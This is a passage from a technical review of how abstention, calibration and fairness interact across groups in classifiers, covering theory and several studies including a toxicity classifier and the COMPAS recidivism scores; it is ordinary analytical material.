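Jones and colleagues base their explanation on a rescaled confidence, which for two classes is c = ½ ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the probability of the chosen answer. A probability of 0.5 gives c = 0, and 0.88 gives c = 1. The *margin* of a case is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong, so a confident error has a large negative margin.

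With a threshold t, the classifier accepts right answers with margins of at least t and wrong answers with margins of −t or less. It abstains on everything in between. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin of at most x, the accuracy on accepted cases is

A(t) = (1 − F(t)) / (F(−t) + 1 − F(t))

Suppose the margins in two groups follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The majority, 90% of cases, has a mean margin of 1, and the minority has a mean margin of −0.5. The table compares results at full coverage and at a threshold of 1.

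| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| Cases answered correctly at t = 1 | 50% | 7% | 46% |
| Cases answered wrongly at t = 1 | 2% | 31% | 5% |
| Coverage at t = 1 | 52% | 38% | 51% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 96% | 18% | 90% |

The threshold removes 86% of the wrong answers and 41% of the right ones in the majority, but 55% of the wrong answers and 78% of the right ones in the minority. An operator who looks only at the last column sees accuracy rise by 11 points. But the minority gets fewer answers than the majority, those answers are less accurate than before, and the minority's share of all accepted errors rises from 33% to 60%.

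Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any symmetric margin distribution that is *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. The left tail of such a distribution thins out at least as fast as an exponential curve, so each equal step to the left cuts off at least as large a share of the remaining tail as the step before. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, as do some distributions with two peaks. For all of them, raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more, and never raises it if it starts below 50%.

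A small increase in the threshold t rejects some errors and some right answers that were previously accepted. Accuracy improves if it rejects a larger share of the accepted errors than of the accepted right answers. When the mean margin is above zero, the cut-off for errors, −t, is further from the mean than the cut-off for right answers, t. The accepted errors are then further out in their tail, where each increase in t removes a larger share of what remains. When the mean is below zero, the accepted right answers are further out, so accuracy falls. This fits CelebA, where accuracy on blond men was below 50% before any abstention.

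Temperature scaling can't help here, since with two classes it leaves the ranking by confidence unchanged.

The theory doesn't account for every accuracy-coverage curve, because real margins are often skewed. It still applies when the skew reinforces the existing trend, for example when a group that already benefits from abstention also has a long tail of confident correct answers. The skew opposed the trend in the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where accuracy at full coverage was above 50% but margins were skewed towards confident errors (skewness −0.30 and −0.33). As coverage decreased, accuracy on both groups rose and then fell, and the theorems don't predict the coverage at which such a reversal happens. They also take the margin distribution as given and don't explain how the data and training method produce it.

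### Comparison with abstention that ignores groups

Abstention can raise a group's accuracy and still leave it further behind other groups. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a *group-agnostic reference*. At every threshold, the reference accepts the same number of correct and incorrect answers as the real classifier, but picks them at random from all the classifier's correct answers and all its incorrect ones. On average, it therefore accepts the same share of correct answers in every group, and the same share of incorrect ones. The reference can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are correct, but it shows what abstention would do if confidence separated correct from incorrect answers equally well in every group.

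In the Gaussian example, the classifier as a whole keeps 58% of its right answers and 24% of its wrong ones. If it kept the same shares for the minority, its accuracy on that group would rise from 31% to 52%, but the actual threshold lowers it to 18%.

On all five datasets the worst group did substantially worse than under the reference. The paper derives a condition that a classifier must meet to match or beat the reference at every threshold, assuming that accuracy at full coverage is above 50% both in the worst group and in the rest:

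f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (1 − A_others(0)) / (1 − A_worst(0))

Here f(0) is the density of a group's margins at zero. It measures how common toss-ups, or answers with a probability close to 0.5, are in that group. The right-hand side is the ratio of the error rates at full coverage. Raising the threshold removes the toss-ups first, and about half of them are wrong in any group. The worst group must therefore have at least as many toss-ups per error as everyone else. If the others have an error rate of 5% and the worst group has one of 40%, toss-ups must be at least eight times as common in the worst group. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success at higher thresholds.

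A model that has learned a misleading cue tends to fail this test because the cue makes it confident. If a network treats a land background as evidence for "landbird", it will make many of its errors on waterbirds with high confidence. For log-concave margins, the condition also implies that if the worst group's distribution has the same shape as the others', it must be narrower, but on Waterbirds it was wider. If the two distributions are identical apart from a shift, as is roughly the case in CheXpert-device, the classifier can't beat the reference at any threshold. In simulations with pairs of bell curves, Jones and colleagues found that some settings beat the reference but most did not.

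### Equal accuracy before abstention

Large accuracy differences at full coverage make the condition harder to meet, so the researchers tried to reduce them by retraining the models with group DRO, then applied the same abstention rule. With the retrained models, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, though it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

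A few of the other groups were exceptions. Accuracy dropped for two MultiNLI groups when overall coverage was around 20%, but the classifier was then answering less than 1% of the cases in those groups. The researchers read the 20 examples from the two groups with the highest confidence and found that 17 were mislabeled. Two CivilComments groups improved only slowly, and removing comments on which annotators disagreed brought the results closer to the general pattern.

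Equal accuracy doesn't ensure this outcome, because two groups can have the same accuracy but very different shares of confident errors. Group DRO doesn't directly optimize the shape of a group's margin distribution, but in these experiments it made the worst group's distribution much more like the average one. This may not hold for every model. In 2026, Surana found that abstention failed on a toxicity classifier trained with group DRO. Group DRO also needs group labels in training, so the developer must know in advance which cue will mislead the model.

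### Training features for sufficiency

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, responded with a training method that targets confidence more directly. A network's features satisfy *sufficiency* if the group adds no information about the label once the features are known. Two people with the same features then have the same chance of being positive, whatever their groups.

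Sufficient features allow a score that is calibrated within every group, and with such a score abstention can't reduce any group's accuracy. Calibration means, for example, that answers with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time in each group, so a group's accuracy on accepted cases equals its average confidence on them. Raising the threshold removes the lowest values from that average, so the average goes up. Lee and colleagues prove the same for precision, the share of positive answers that are right. An operator who knows the group of each new case could in principle get the same guarantee by calibrating each group's scores after training. Training for sufficiency removes the need to know each new case's group.

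The method alternates between two steps:

1. It fits a separate classifier for each group, all using the same features.
2. It adjusts the features to reduce the ordinary loss plus a penalty. For each example, the penalty compares the classifier for the example's own group with the classifier for a randomly drawn group. It is 0.7 times the average of ln(own classifier's probability for the true label) − ln(random classifier's probability for it).

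If the group's own classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the difference in natural log probability is 0.41. If both give it 0.8, the difference is zero. The penalty therefore favours features from which every group's classifier would learn the same rule. A single joint classifier makes the final predictions.

The experiments used versions of three of the earlier datasets and Adult, a set of US census records with income as the label. To create a strong bias in Adult, the researchers kept only 50 of the high earners of one sex. The table gives accuracy and the precision gap between the two groups, both averaged over coverage levels.

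| Dataset | Accuracy: ERM | Accuracy: group DRO | Accuracy: sufficiency | Precision gap: ERM | Precision gap: group DRO | Precision gap: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.852 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

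Sufficiency training gave the smallest precision gap on all four datasets, but on Adult it lowered average accuracy by more than 4 points. On CheXpert-device, group DRO left a larger gap than ERM did. ERM's low accuracy on CelebA is odd for a method that minimises average loss, so that baseline may have been weak.

These results don't show that the method fixes the failures in the 2020 experiments, because Lee and colleagues define groups by the cue alone, such as men and women, whereas Jones and colleagues split them further by label. The guarantee can't extend to those finer groups. Every blond man has the label "blond", so a score calibrated among blond men would have to be 1 for all of them. Abstention can raise accuracy on men as a whole while lowering it on blond men.

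*Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, extends the idea from classes to numerical predictions. It proves that every subgroup's performance improves as coverage falls if the features satisfy sufficiency, or if the predicted mean and variance are calibrated.

### Later evidence

The problem persists on Waterbirds with newer models. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. These vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, so they could be tested without training on Waterbirds and its skewed backgrounds. Confidence was the difference between the two largest logits, which with two classes ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does. The paper used two styles of description with each model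 and a target coverage of 80%. Worst-group error was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of the six combinations of model and description style. For OpenAI's CLIP with descriptions naming bird species, it was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference.

On NICO++, however, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, no context did clearly worse than the reference. This may be partly because each group is a whole context containing many kinds of object, so no group consists only of images whose background is associated with the wrong answer.

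Sahoo and colleagues also tried a post-hoc remedy, ranking images by the largest logit alone. With the species descriptions on Waterbirds, the usual confidence left coverage of the least-answered group 13 to 22 points below overall coverage. The largest logit reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but it raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points and did not clearly change worst-group error. On NICO++ it raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model there, adding random noise to the original confidence would have been at least as good a way to even out coverage. An operator therefore has to test such a change on each dataset, with group labels for the test cases.

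Thresholds give a more favourable result in *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of labels that should contain the true one at a stated rate, such as 90%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that one model's sets contained the true label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. The paper attributes this shortfall, like the abstention failures, to applying one threshold to two different distributions of scores. Using a separate threshold for each group removed most of the shortfall without retraining. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the choice of training method changed the worst group's rate by up to 36 points with a shared threshold and by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

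Training still matters for abstention. With two classes, a prediction set that contains both labels amounts to abstaining, so an operator can reach the 90% target with a poor model by returning both labels more often. Octadion and colleagues found that robust training tended to give the worst group smaller, more informative sets once each group had its own threshold, but the evidence was too weak to rank the training methods.

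Abstention can also burden a group by leaving more of its cases unanswered. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue that small subgroups are burdened most, because scarce data lead to low confidence. Their classifier abstains only when the data rule out both answers, as they would for 100 people with identical records of whom exactly 50 are positive. When a subgroup just has too little data, the classifier relies on the larger groups that contain it.

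*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) found a less regular pattern in school mathematics. The study used three neural networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The validation data came from 1,493 students on the learning platform Eedi, with 100 answers each. Withholding the 20% of predictions that varied most under Monte Carlo dropout raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, from about 72%. The table shows how often the networks abstained for different students.

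| Students | Share of predictions withheld |
|---|---|
| By gender (female, male, unspecified) | 19–22% |
| By ability, in quarters | 16–23% |
| Years 5–8 | 15–18% |
| Years 9–11 | 22–29% |

Mitton and colleagues suggest that older students have higher abstention rates because their questions are harder, and don't regard the difference as unfair. An operator who wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each year group. Even when groups have similar abstention rates, as with gender, abstention may not improve accuracy equally for each group, which was the concern in the 2020 experiments.

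The weakest quarter of students had the lowest abstention rate, 16 to 17%. The researchers see this as an advantage of the method, since it doesn't send weak students to a teacher by default. But the networks also tended to predict failure on hard questions with high confidence. If such predictions partly explain the low abstention rate, a student who has improved could get a confident but wrong forecast of failure that no threshold would filter out.

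## A toxicity classifier trained in three ways

In the 2020 experiments, abstention worked for nearly every group when the model was trained with group DRO. In May 2026, Surana found the opposite on comments from the same source. The more the group DRO model abstained, the higher its error rate on the remaining comments. Surana also applied temperature scaling, abstention and group-specific thresholds to models trained by ERM and by reweighting, so we can compare which problems each training method leaves for these adjustments to fix.

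Surana drew 200,000 comments from the 1.8 million in Civil Comments, of which 8% are toxic, and used 160,000 for training, 20,000 for fitting the adjustments and 20,000 for testing. The base model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In training, a comment's group depended on its label and on the first identity it mentioned. Comments that mention no identity form the *background*, which includes 18,217 of the test comments. The results cover eight identities, each with between 83 (Jewish people) and 566 (women) test comments.

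### Ranking between groups

A group's own AUROC measures whether its toxic comments get higher scores than its acceptable ones. A moderator who applies one threshold to all comments also needs the order to hold between groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, introduced two measures of this:

- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a random toxic comment from the background gets a higher score than a random acceptable comment that mentions the identity.
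- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a random toxic comment that mentions the identity gets a higher score than a random acceptable one from the background.

A low BPSN with a high BNSP means the model scores a group's comments too high, which causes false alarms under a shared threshold. In a constructed example from Borkan and colleagues, a model separates toxic from acceptable comments perfectly within a group but gives the whole group inflated scores. The group's own AUROC and its BNSP are both 1.0, but its BPSN is 0.76. They found a more extreme case in an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity-scoring service. For simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", the BPSN was 0.43, so acceptable sentences with the word usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. The BPSN rose to 0.91 in a later version, for which the developers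 had added non-toxic training examples containing such words.

Surana's ERM model had the same weakness in a milder form. Its overall AUROC was 0.940 and its overall error rate was 5.35%. Its BPSN for comments mentioning white people was only 0.780, which means that an acceptable comment mentioning white people scored higher than a toxic background comment in about 22% of such pairs. The error rate on comments mentioning white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than on background comments.

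| Measure | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN, white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP, white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Overall ECE | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Background ECE | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| ECE gap, white people | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| ECE gap, Black people | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| ECE gap, Jewish people | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
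| ECE gap, women | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |

The ECE gap is a group's ECE minus the background's.

Reweighting raised BPSN by 0.06 to 0.12 for all eight identities, and group DRO also raised it, mostly by less. Both methods lowered BNSP wherever there were enough toxic comments to measure it. AUROC within each group hardly changed, so the methods had lowered the scores of comments about identities relative to the background without making the model better at separating toxic from non-toxic comments within a group. An operator who knows which identity a comment mentions could in principle make a similar trade-off after training by subtracting a constant from that group's ERM scores.

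### Calibration under each kind of training

The ERM model's low overall ECE mostly reflects the background, which is 91% of the test set. ECE was 0.029 to 0.134 higher for each of the eight identities than for the background. Reweighting widened all eight gaps. Group DRO nearly closed them, but only because calibration had become poor everywhere.

Reweighting should make the model's probabilities too high for real comments, because it gives toxic and acceptable comments about each identity roughly equal weight, so the model learns as if about half of all comments were toxic. This distortion should be largest where toxic comments are rarest, as in the background, but ECE rose only to 0.025 there. The distortion therefore can't by itself explain the much larger increases for comments about white and Black people.

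Reweighting moved the scores towards both extremes. On acceptable comments about white people, the average score fell from 0.214 under ERM to 0.129 under reweighting, but the share scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. Overfitting to a few heavily weighted comments could explain this, though Surana did not test it. Under group DRO, most scores on acceptable comments rose.

### Three attempted repairs

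Surana searched for the best temperature between 0.5 and 5 on the validation comments. It was 1.0 for all three models, so temperature scaling left their predicted probabilities unchanged.

Group-specific thresholds did little better. On the ERM model, they reduced the error gap for comments about white people from +0.199 to +0.197 and increased the gap for comments about Muslims from +0.093 to +0.112. On groups of 276 and 247 comments, these changes amount to less than one comment and about five. Surana blames a tail of confident errors, but the ERM model gave almost no acceptable comments extreme scores. The result may be explained more simply by the model's AUROC of only 0.763 among comments about white people, which means that toxic and acceptable comments overlapped over much of the score range.

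Abstention was the only repair that clearly helped, and only for some groups.

| Coverage (ERM) | Overall error rate | Gap, white people | Gap, Muslims | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 points | +9.3 | +3.6 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 |

The overall error rate fell by a factor of seven. For comments about white people, Surana reports that the rate stayed at or above 14% at every coverage level for all three models. The table implies about 12% for ERM at 70% coverage, perhaps because one calculation measures coverage within the group and the other over all comments. By either figure, the group's error rate was still more than ten times the overall rate.

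Abstention doesn't help when a model gives an acceptable comment a toxicity score of 0.99. The ERM model gave no such scores to acceptable comments about white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people, the three groups for which Surana reports them. The reweighted model gave them to 3.8%, 2.5% and 4.3% of these comments, and the group DRO model to 3.3%, 1.5% and 2.1%. The groups are small, so the reweighted model's percentages represent only about seven, five and four comments. One of these comments was a statistical remark comparing how often police shoot white and Black people. ERM scored it 0.68, reweighting 0.99 and group DRO 0.98. With an abstention threshold of 0.9, the ERM model would have left the remark to a human moderator, while the other two would have flagged it.

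These false alarms can't explain why errors about white people also survived under ERM. The comments that the ERM model dropped between 80% and 70% coverage had an error rate of nearly 5%. Since the model was well calibrated overall, its confidence threshold at 70% coverage was probably about 0.95 or higher. Only about one acceptable comment about white people scored above 0.9. If the table measures coverage over all comments, most of the surviving errors must therefore have been toxic comments that the model confidently passed as acceptable. The reported percentages imply that about a third of the test comments about white people were toxic, so there were enough of them to produce these errors.

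### How much of the calibration gap is noise

Binning tends to understate miscalibration when data are plentiful, but in small samples chance inflates the estimate. A bin of five comments, each with a score of 0.5, can't contain exactly 50% toxic comments, so it shows an error even if the model is perfectly calibrated. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

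*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calls this *folding*, because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the error distribution onto the positive half. If the true error at some score is zero and its estimate has a standard error σ, the measured absolute error averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Folding inflates the measured error less as the true error grows. In the paper's example, a true error of 0.010 is measured as 0.025 on average, and one of 0.045 as 0.047.

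To estimate roughly how large the effect could be in the toxicity study, suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, half of a group's comments score near zero, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 14 of 15 bins. The expected ECE is then about 0.95/√n for a group with n comments.

| Group | Comments | ECE, ERM | ECE, reweighting | ECE expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.10 |
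| Black people | 146 | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.08 |
| White people | 276 | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.06 |
| Women | 566 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.04 |
| Background | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

Real scores may be more concentrated near zero, which would lower the figures in the last column. Even so, chance could explain much of the ERM model's gap between identity groups and the background, but not the reweighted model's results on white and Black people.

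Surana treats a gap as significant if its bootstrap interval excludes zero. A bootstrap redraws the test comments at random many times and recalculates the ECE each time. Each redraw adds noise to what is already in the sample, so folding pushes the interval upwards, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out. The ERM intervals show this symptom. The gaps for white and Black people are both near the bottom of their intervals, at 0.077 (interval 0.064 to 0.144) and 0.085 (interval 0.077 to 0.180).

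Six of the eight identity groups in the toxicity study have fewer than 500 comments. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known calibration, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeded 10 percentage points, and detecting 2 points took more than 10,000 cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

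In two other audits, apparent group differences disappeared. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, tested a skin-cancer classifier on a dataset with about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. Calibration looked worse for dark skin until they drew equally large samples from both groups. Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, but simulations with known calibration confirmed that sample size alone could inflate the measured error. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding of significant calibration gaps between groups in detectors of faked video. The calculation had mishandled tied scores when sorting them into bins, which also distorts results most in small groups. Correcting this reduced each group's measured error by a factor of two to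 four.

Several corrections exist for the error that chance adds to these measurements. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recommend a debiased estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected effect of chance from each bin's squared error. For ordinary ECE, they estimate this effect by simulation. They treat the observed rate in each bin as the truth, draw new rates around it, and subtract the average increase in ECE. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that this kind of subtraction removes too little when a model is nearly calibrated, because the observed rates already contain noise. They instead shrink the whole error curve by one factor, chosen so that the shrunken curve plus noise would produce the observed error. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, using one common smoothing method, the average measured error was 0.0245 without correction,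 0.0139 with subtraction and 0.0083 with shrinking. For clearly miscalibrated models, shrinking sometimes overcorrected slightly.

A simpler method is to repeatedly draw 83 background comments, calculate the ECE of each sample, and compare these values with the ECE of the 83 comments about Jewish people. This removes the difference in sample size, but not the effect of differently distributed scores.

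The identity groups add up to 2,427 comments, but only 1,783 test comments lie outside the background. Some comments must count towards more than one group in the results, even though Surana describes assigning each to a single group. Because of this overlap, the eight gaps are not independent findings.

### A temperature of 1.0 with poor calibration

A fitted temperature of 1.0 is unsurprising for the ERM model, whose overall ECE was 0.013. The same value looks strange for the group DRO model, whose ECE was 0.134. Surana attributes this to group DRO breaking the link between confidence and correctness. But that alone would not produce a temperature of 1.0, because the fit would still bring confidence roughly into line with accuracy.

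The two figures are compatible if the scores are mostly too high. Temperature scaling moves scores towards 0.5 or away from it, but it can't move them all down. Suppose a model scores 80 comments at 0.2 and 20 comments at 0.8, and 8 comments in each group are toxic. The true rates are 10% and 40%, so both scores are too high. Yet the model has 0.8 confidence in every answer and gets 80 of the 100 right, so the best temperature is exactly 1.0. The ECE is 0.16 if the bins are based on the score, but zero if they are based on confidence. Surana doesn't specify which version the study used.

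Platt scaling, with its added offset, corrects this example completely. It lowers the scores to 0.1 and 0.4, which gives the model 0.9 confidence in the first 80 answers and 0.6 in the other 20. This also makes abstention useful. Before the correction, an operator who wanted 80% coverage had to choose among equally confident answers and could expect a 20% error rate. Afterwards, the 80 most confident answers have a 10% error rate.

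The group DRO model may have failed at abstention for the same reason. Its AUROC of 0.928 was close to ERM's, so it still ranked most toxic comments above most acceptable ones. The upward shift in its scores on acceptable comments also fits this explanation. Surana fitted a temperature but no offset, so the study doesn't show whether the failure could be repaired after training.

There may also be a problem in the calculations. Getting exactly 1.0 three times could reflect a coarse search or a fitting error. The overall ECE of 0.134 is also hard to reconcile with the group figures, which were 0.118 for the background and at most 0.145 for the eight identities. When all groups use the same bins, overall ECE can't exceed the weighted average ECE of the separate groups that make up the data. The study may have calculated the overall and group figures in different ways.

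### Choosing a model

Surana concludes that reweighting is "the more defensible practical choice", citing better calibration, compatibility with abstention and equivalent ranking. Reweighting did have a lower overall ECE than group DRO, and abstention reduced its errors, though less steeply than it reduced ERM's. But reweighting's ECE was higher than ERM's on all eight identities and higher than group DRO's on five, including 0.257 against 0.135 for white people. Reweighting also scored more acceptable comments above 0.99 than either of the other methods did.

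The better choice depends on how the operator uses the scores. If a platform automatically removes comments that score above a very high threshold, ERM is safest for harmless comments about identities. If moderators review comments in order of score, reweighting makes them less likely to see a harmless comment about an identity before a toxic background comment, but it also ranks some toxic comments about identities lower.

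None of the three models is safe to use on a different platform without new tests. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, the ERM model's AUROC fell to 0.564, barely better than chance. The study also tested only one type of model, a small one, and larger models may behave differently.

### Two results for group DRO

Jones and colleagues had success with group DRO on Civil Comments, and Surana found that it failed on the same dataset, but their experiments differed in many ways.

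| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Training comments | 269,038, all annotated for identity | 160,000, sampled from the full collection |
| Groups | Toxic or not, with or without a mention of Christianity | Toxic or not, by first identity mentioned |
| Tuning | Several settings tried; version with the best worst-group accuracy kept | Step size for group weights cut from 0.01 to 0.001 |
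| Effect of abstention | Accuracy rose on average and in the worst group | Overall error rate rose |

One possible cause is the group weights, which should favour the groups with the highest loss. In Surana's run, the background still had 83% of the weight after the cut in step size. This could happen if the algorithm updates only the groups present in each batch. About 15 of the 16 comments in each batch would be background, while a comment about Jewish people would appear in roughly one batch in 15. The background's weight would then grow at almost every step. But the smallest group in the earlier experiment was also rare, at 0.9% of the training comments, so rarity alone may not explain the difference.

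The definition of the groups matters too. Jones and colleagues needed to balance only four groups and reported results only for those. Their model may have performed badly on comments about white people or Muslims without this showing in the results. But the definition of the groups can't fully explain the conflict, because their model's average accuracy also rose with abstention.

Borkan and colleagues had annotators label identities in only 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments. Jones and colleagues left out the rest, but Surana sampled from the full collection, so the background may include many comments that mention an identity but have no annotation for it. If so, Group DRO trained on partly wrong group labels, and the comparisons with the background are less clear.

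Tuning could also explain the difference. Jones and colleagues evaluated their group DRO model after each pass through the data and kept the version from the first pass, because it had the best worst-group accuracy. Surana reports no such selection. A version that does well on one measure may still be poor at giving its correct predictions higher confidence than its wrong ones.

Separating most of these causes would require new training runs that change one condition at a time. A simple upward shift in the scores is easier to check for, because the check needs only the group DRO model's existing scores and the validation labels. If abstention still raised the error rate after an offset was fitted, the cause would have to be something else in the training.

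## Recidivism scores with equal calibration and unequal error rates

In the toxicity study, the group DRO model's scores appeared to be too high, so a simple offset might have repaired it. Error rates can also differ widely between groups when scores already match observed frequencies in every group, and recalibration then has nothing to correct. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of *recidivism*, or committing further crimes. Its inputs include criminal record, employment and housing, but not race.

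### What each side measured

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with court and jail records from the two years after scoring. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports the results and counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest. The table covers 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
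|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled high-risk, among those without a new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low-risk, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those labelled high-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw the two middle rows as evidence of bias against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races (last row). Other critics of ProPublica's report found that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at roughly the same rate. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) confirmed both replies on the same data, but also found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs.

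COMPAS scores rank people by risk but don't give probabilities. An operator could replace each score with the rearrest rate observed at that score, but as with temperature scaling, the same people would stay above the cut-off, so the false positive and false negative rates would not change.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the reliability of the labels but has little effect on the two error rates. The data also use new arrests to measure recidivism, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so any difference between groups in how often offenders are caught would distort every row of the table.

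### How base rates drive error rates apart

Chouldechova explains the unequal error rates with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of people labelled high-risk who have a new arrest. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool labelled low-risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool labelled high-risk.

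The identity follows from counting labels. People correctly labeled high-risk make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each of them there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly labeled high-risk. Dividing the share wrongly labeled high-risk by 1 − p, the share of people without a new arrest, gives the FPR. The table shows the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people each, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

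| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 233 | 140 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 0.47 | 0.20 |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests. But the group with the higher base rate has proportionally more people wrongly labeled high risk and fewer people without a new arrest, so its false positive rate is higher.

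Lowering that group's FPR to 0.20 while keeping its PPV at 0.6 would raise its FNR to 0.7. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS had the same PPV and FPR for black defendants as for white defendants, it would miss about 70% of the black defendants with a new arrest, up from 28%. The alternative is to let PPV differ between groups, for example by using different cut-offs, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases.

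Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People in the negative class have the same average score in both groups.
- People in the positive class have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is short. A calibrated score has an average equal to the base rate p. If x is the average score in the negative class and y the average in the positive class, then p = py + (1 − p)x, or

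x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, removing all group information from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing in them that helps prediction.

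Despite these results, a calibrated score can have equal error rates across groups at one particular cut-off, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out. Suppose half of one group scores 0.80 and half 0.20, while in another group 38% score 0.63 and 62% score 0.10. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, a cut-off of 0.5 gives an FPR and an FNR of about 20% in each, but a high-risk label is right 80% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second.

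Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings, training without fairness constraints is enough to produce calibration within groups. They also prove that the closer such a score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates *separation*, the condition that people with the same outcome have similarly distributed scores whatever their group. A developer therefore can't rely on a better fit to the same data to equalise the error rates.

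### Equalising one error rate by withholding information

An operator can keep scores calibrated and still equalise one kind of error between groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) measure error as x, the average score of people without a new arrest, and 1 − y, where y is the average score of people with one. They assume that the operator cannot improve predictions for the group with more errors, so their method makes predictions worse for the other group by replacing the individual scores of a random share α of its members with that group's base rate.

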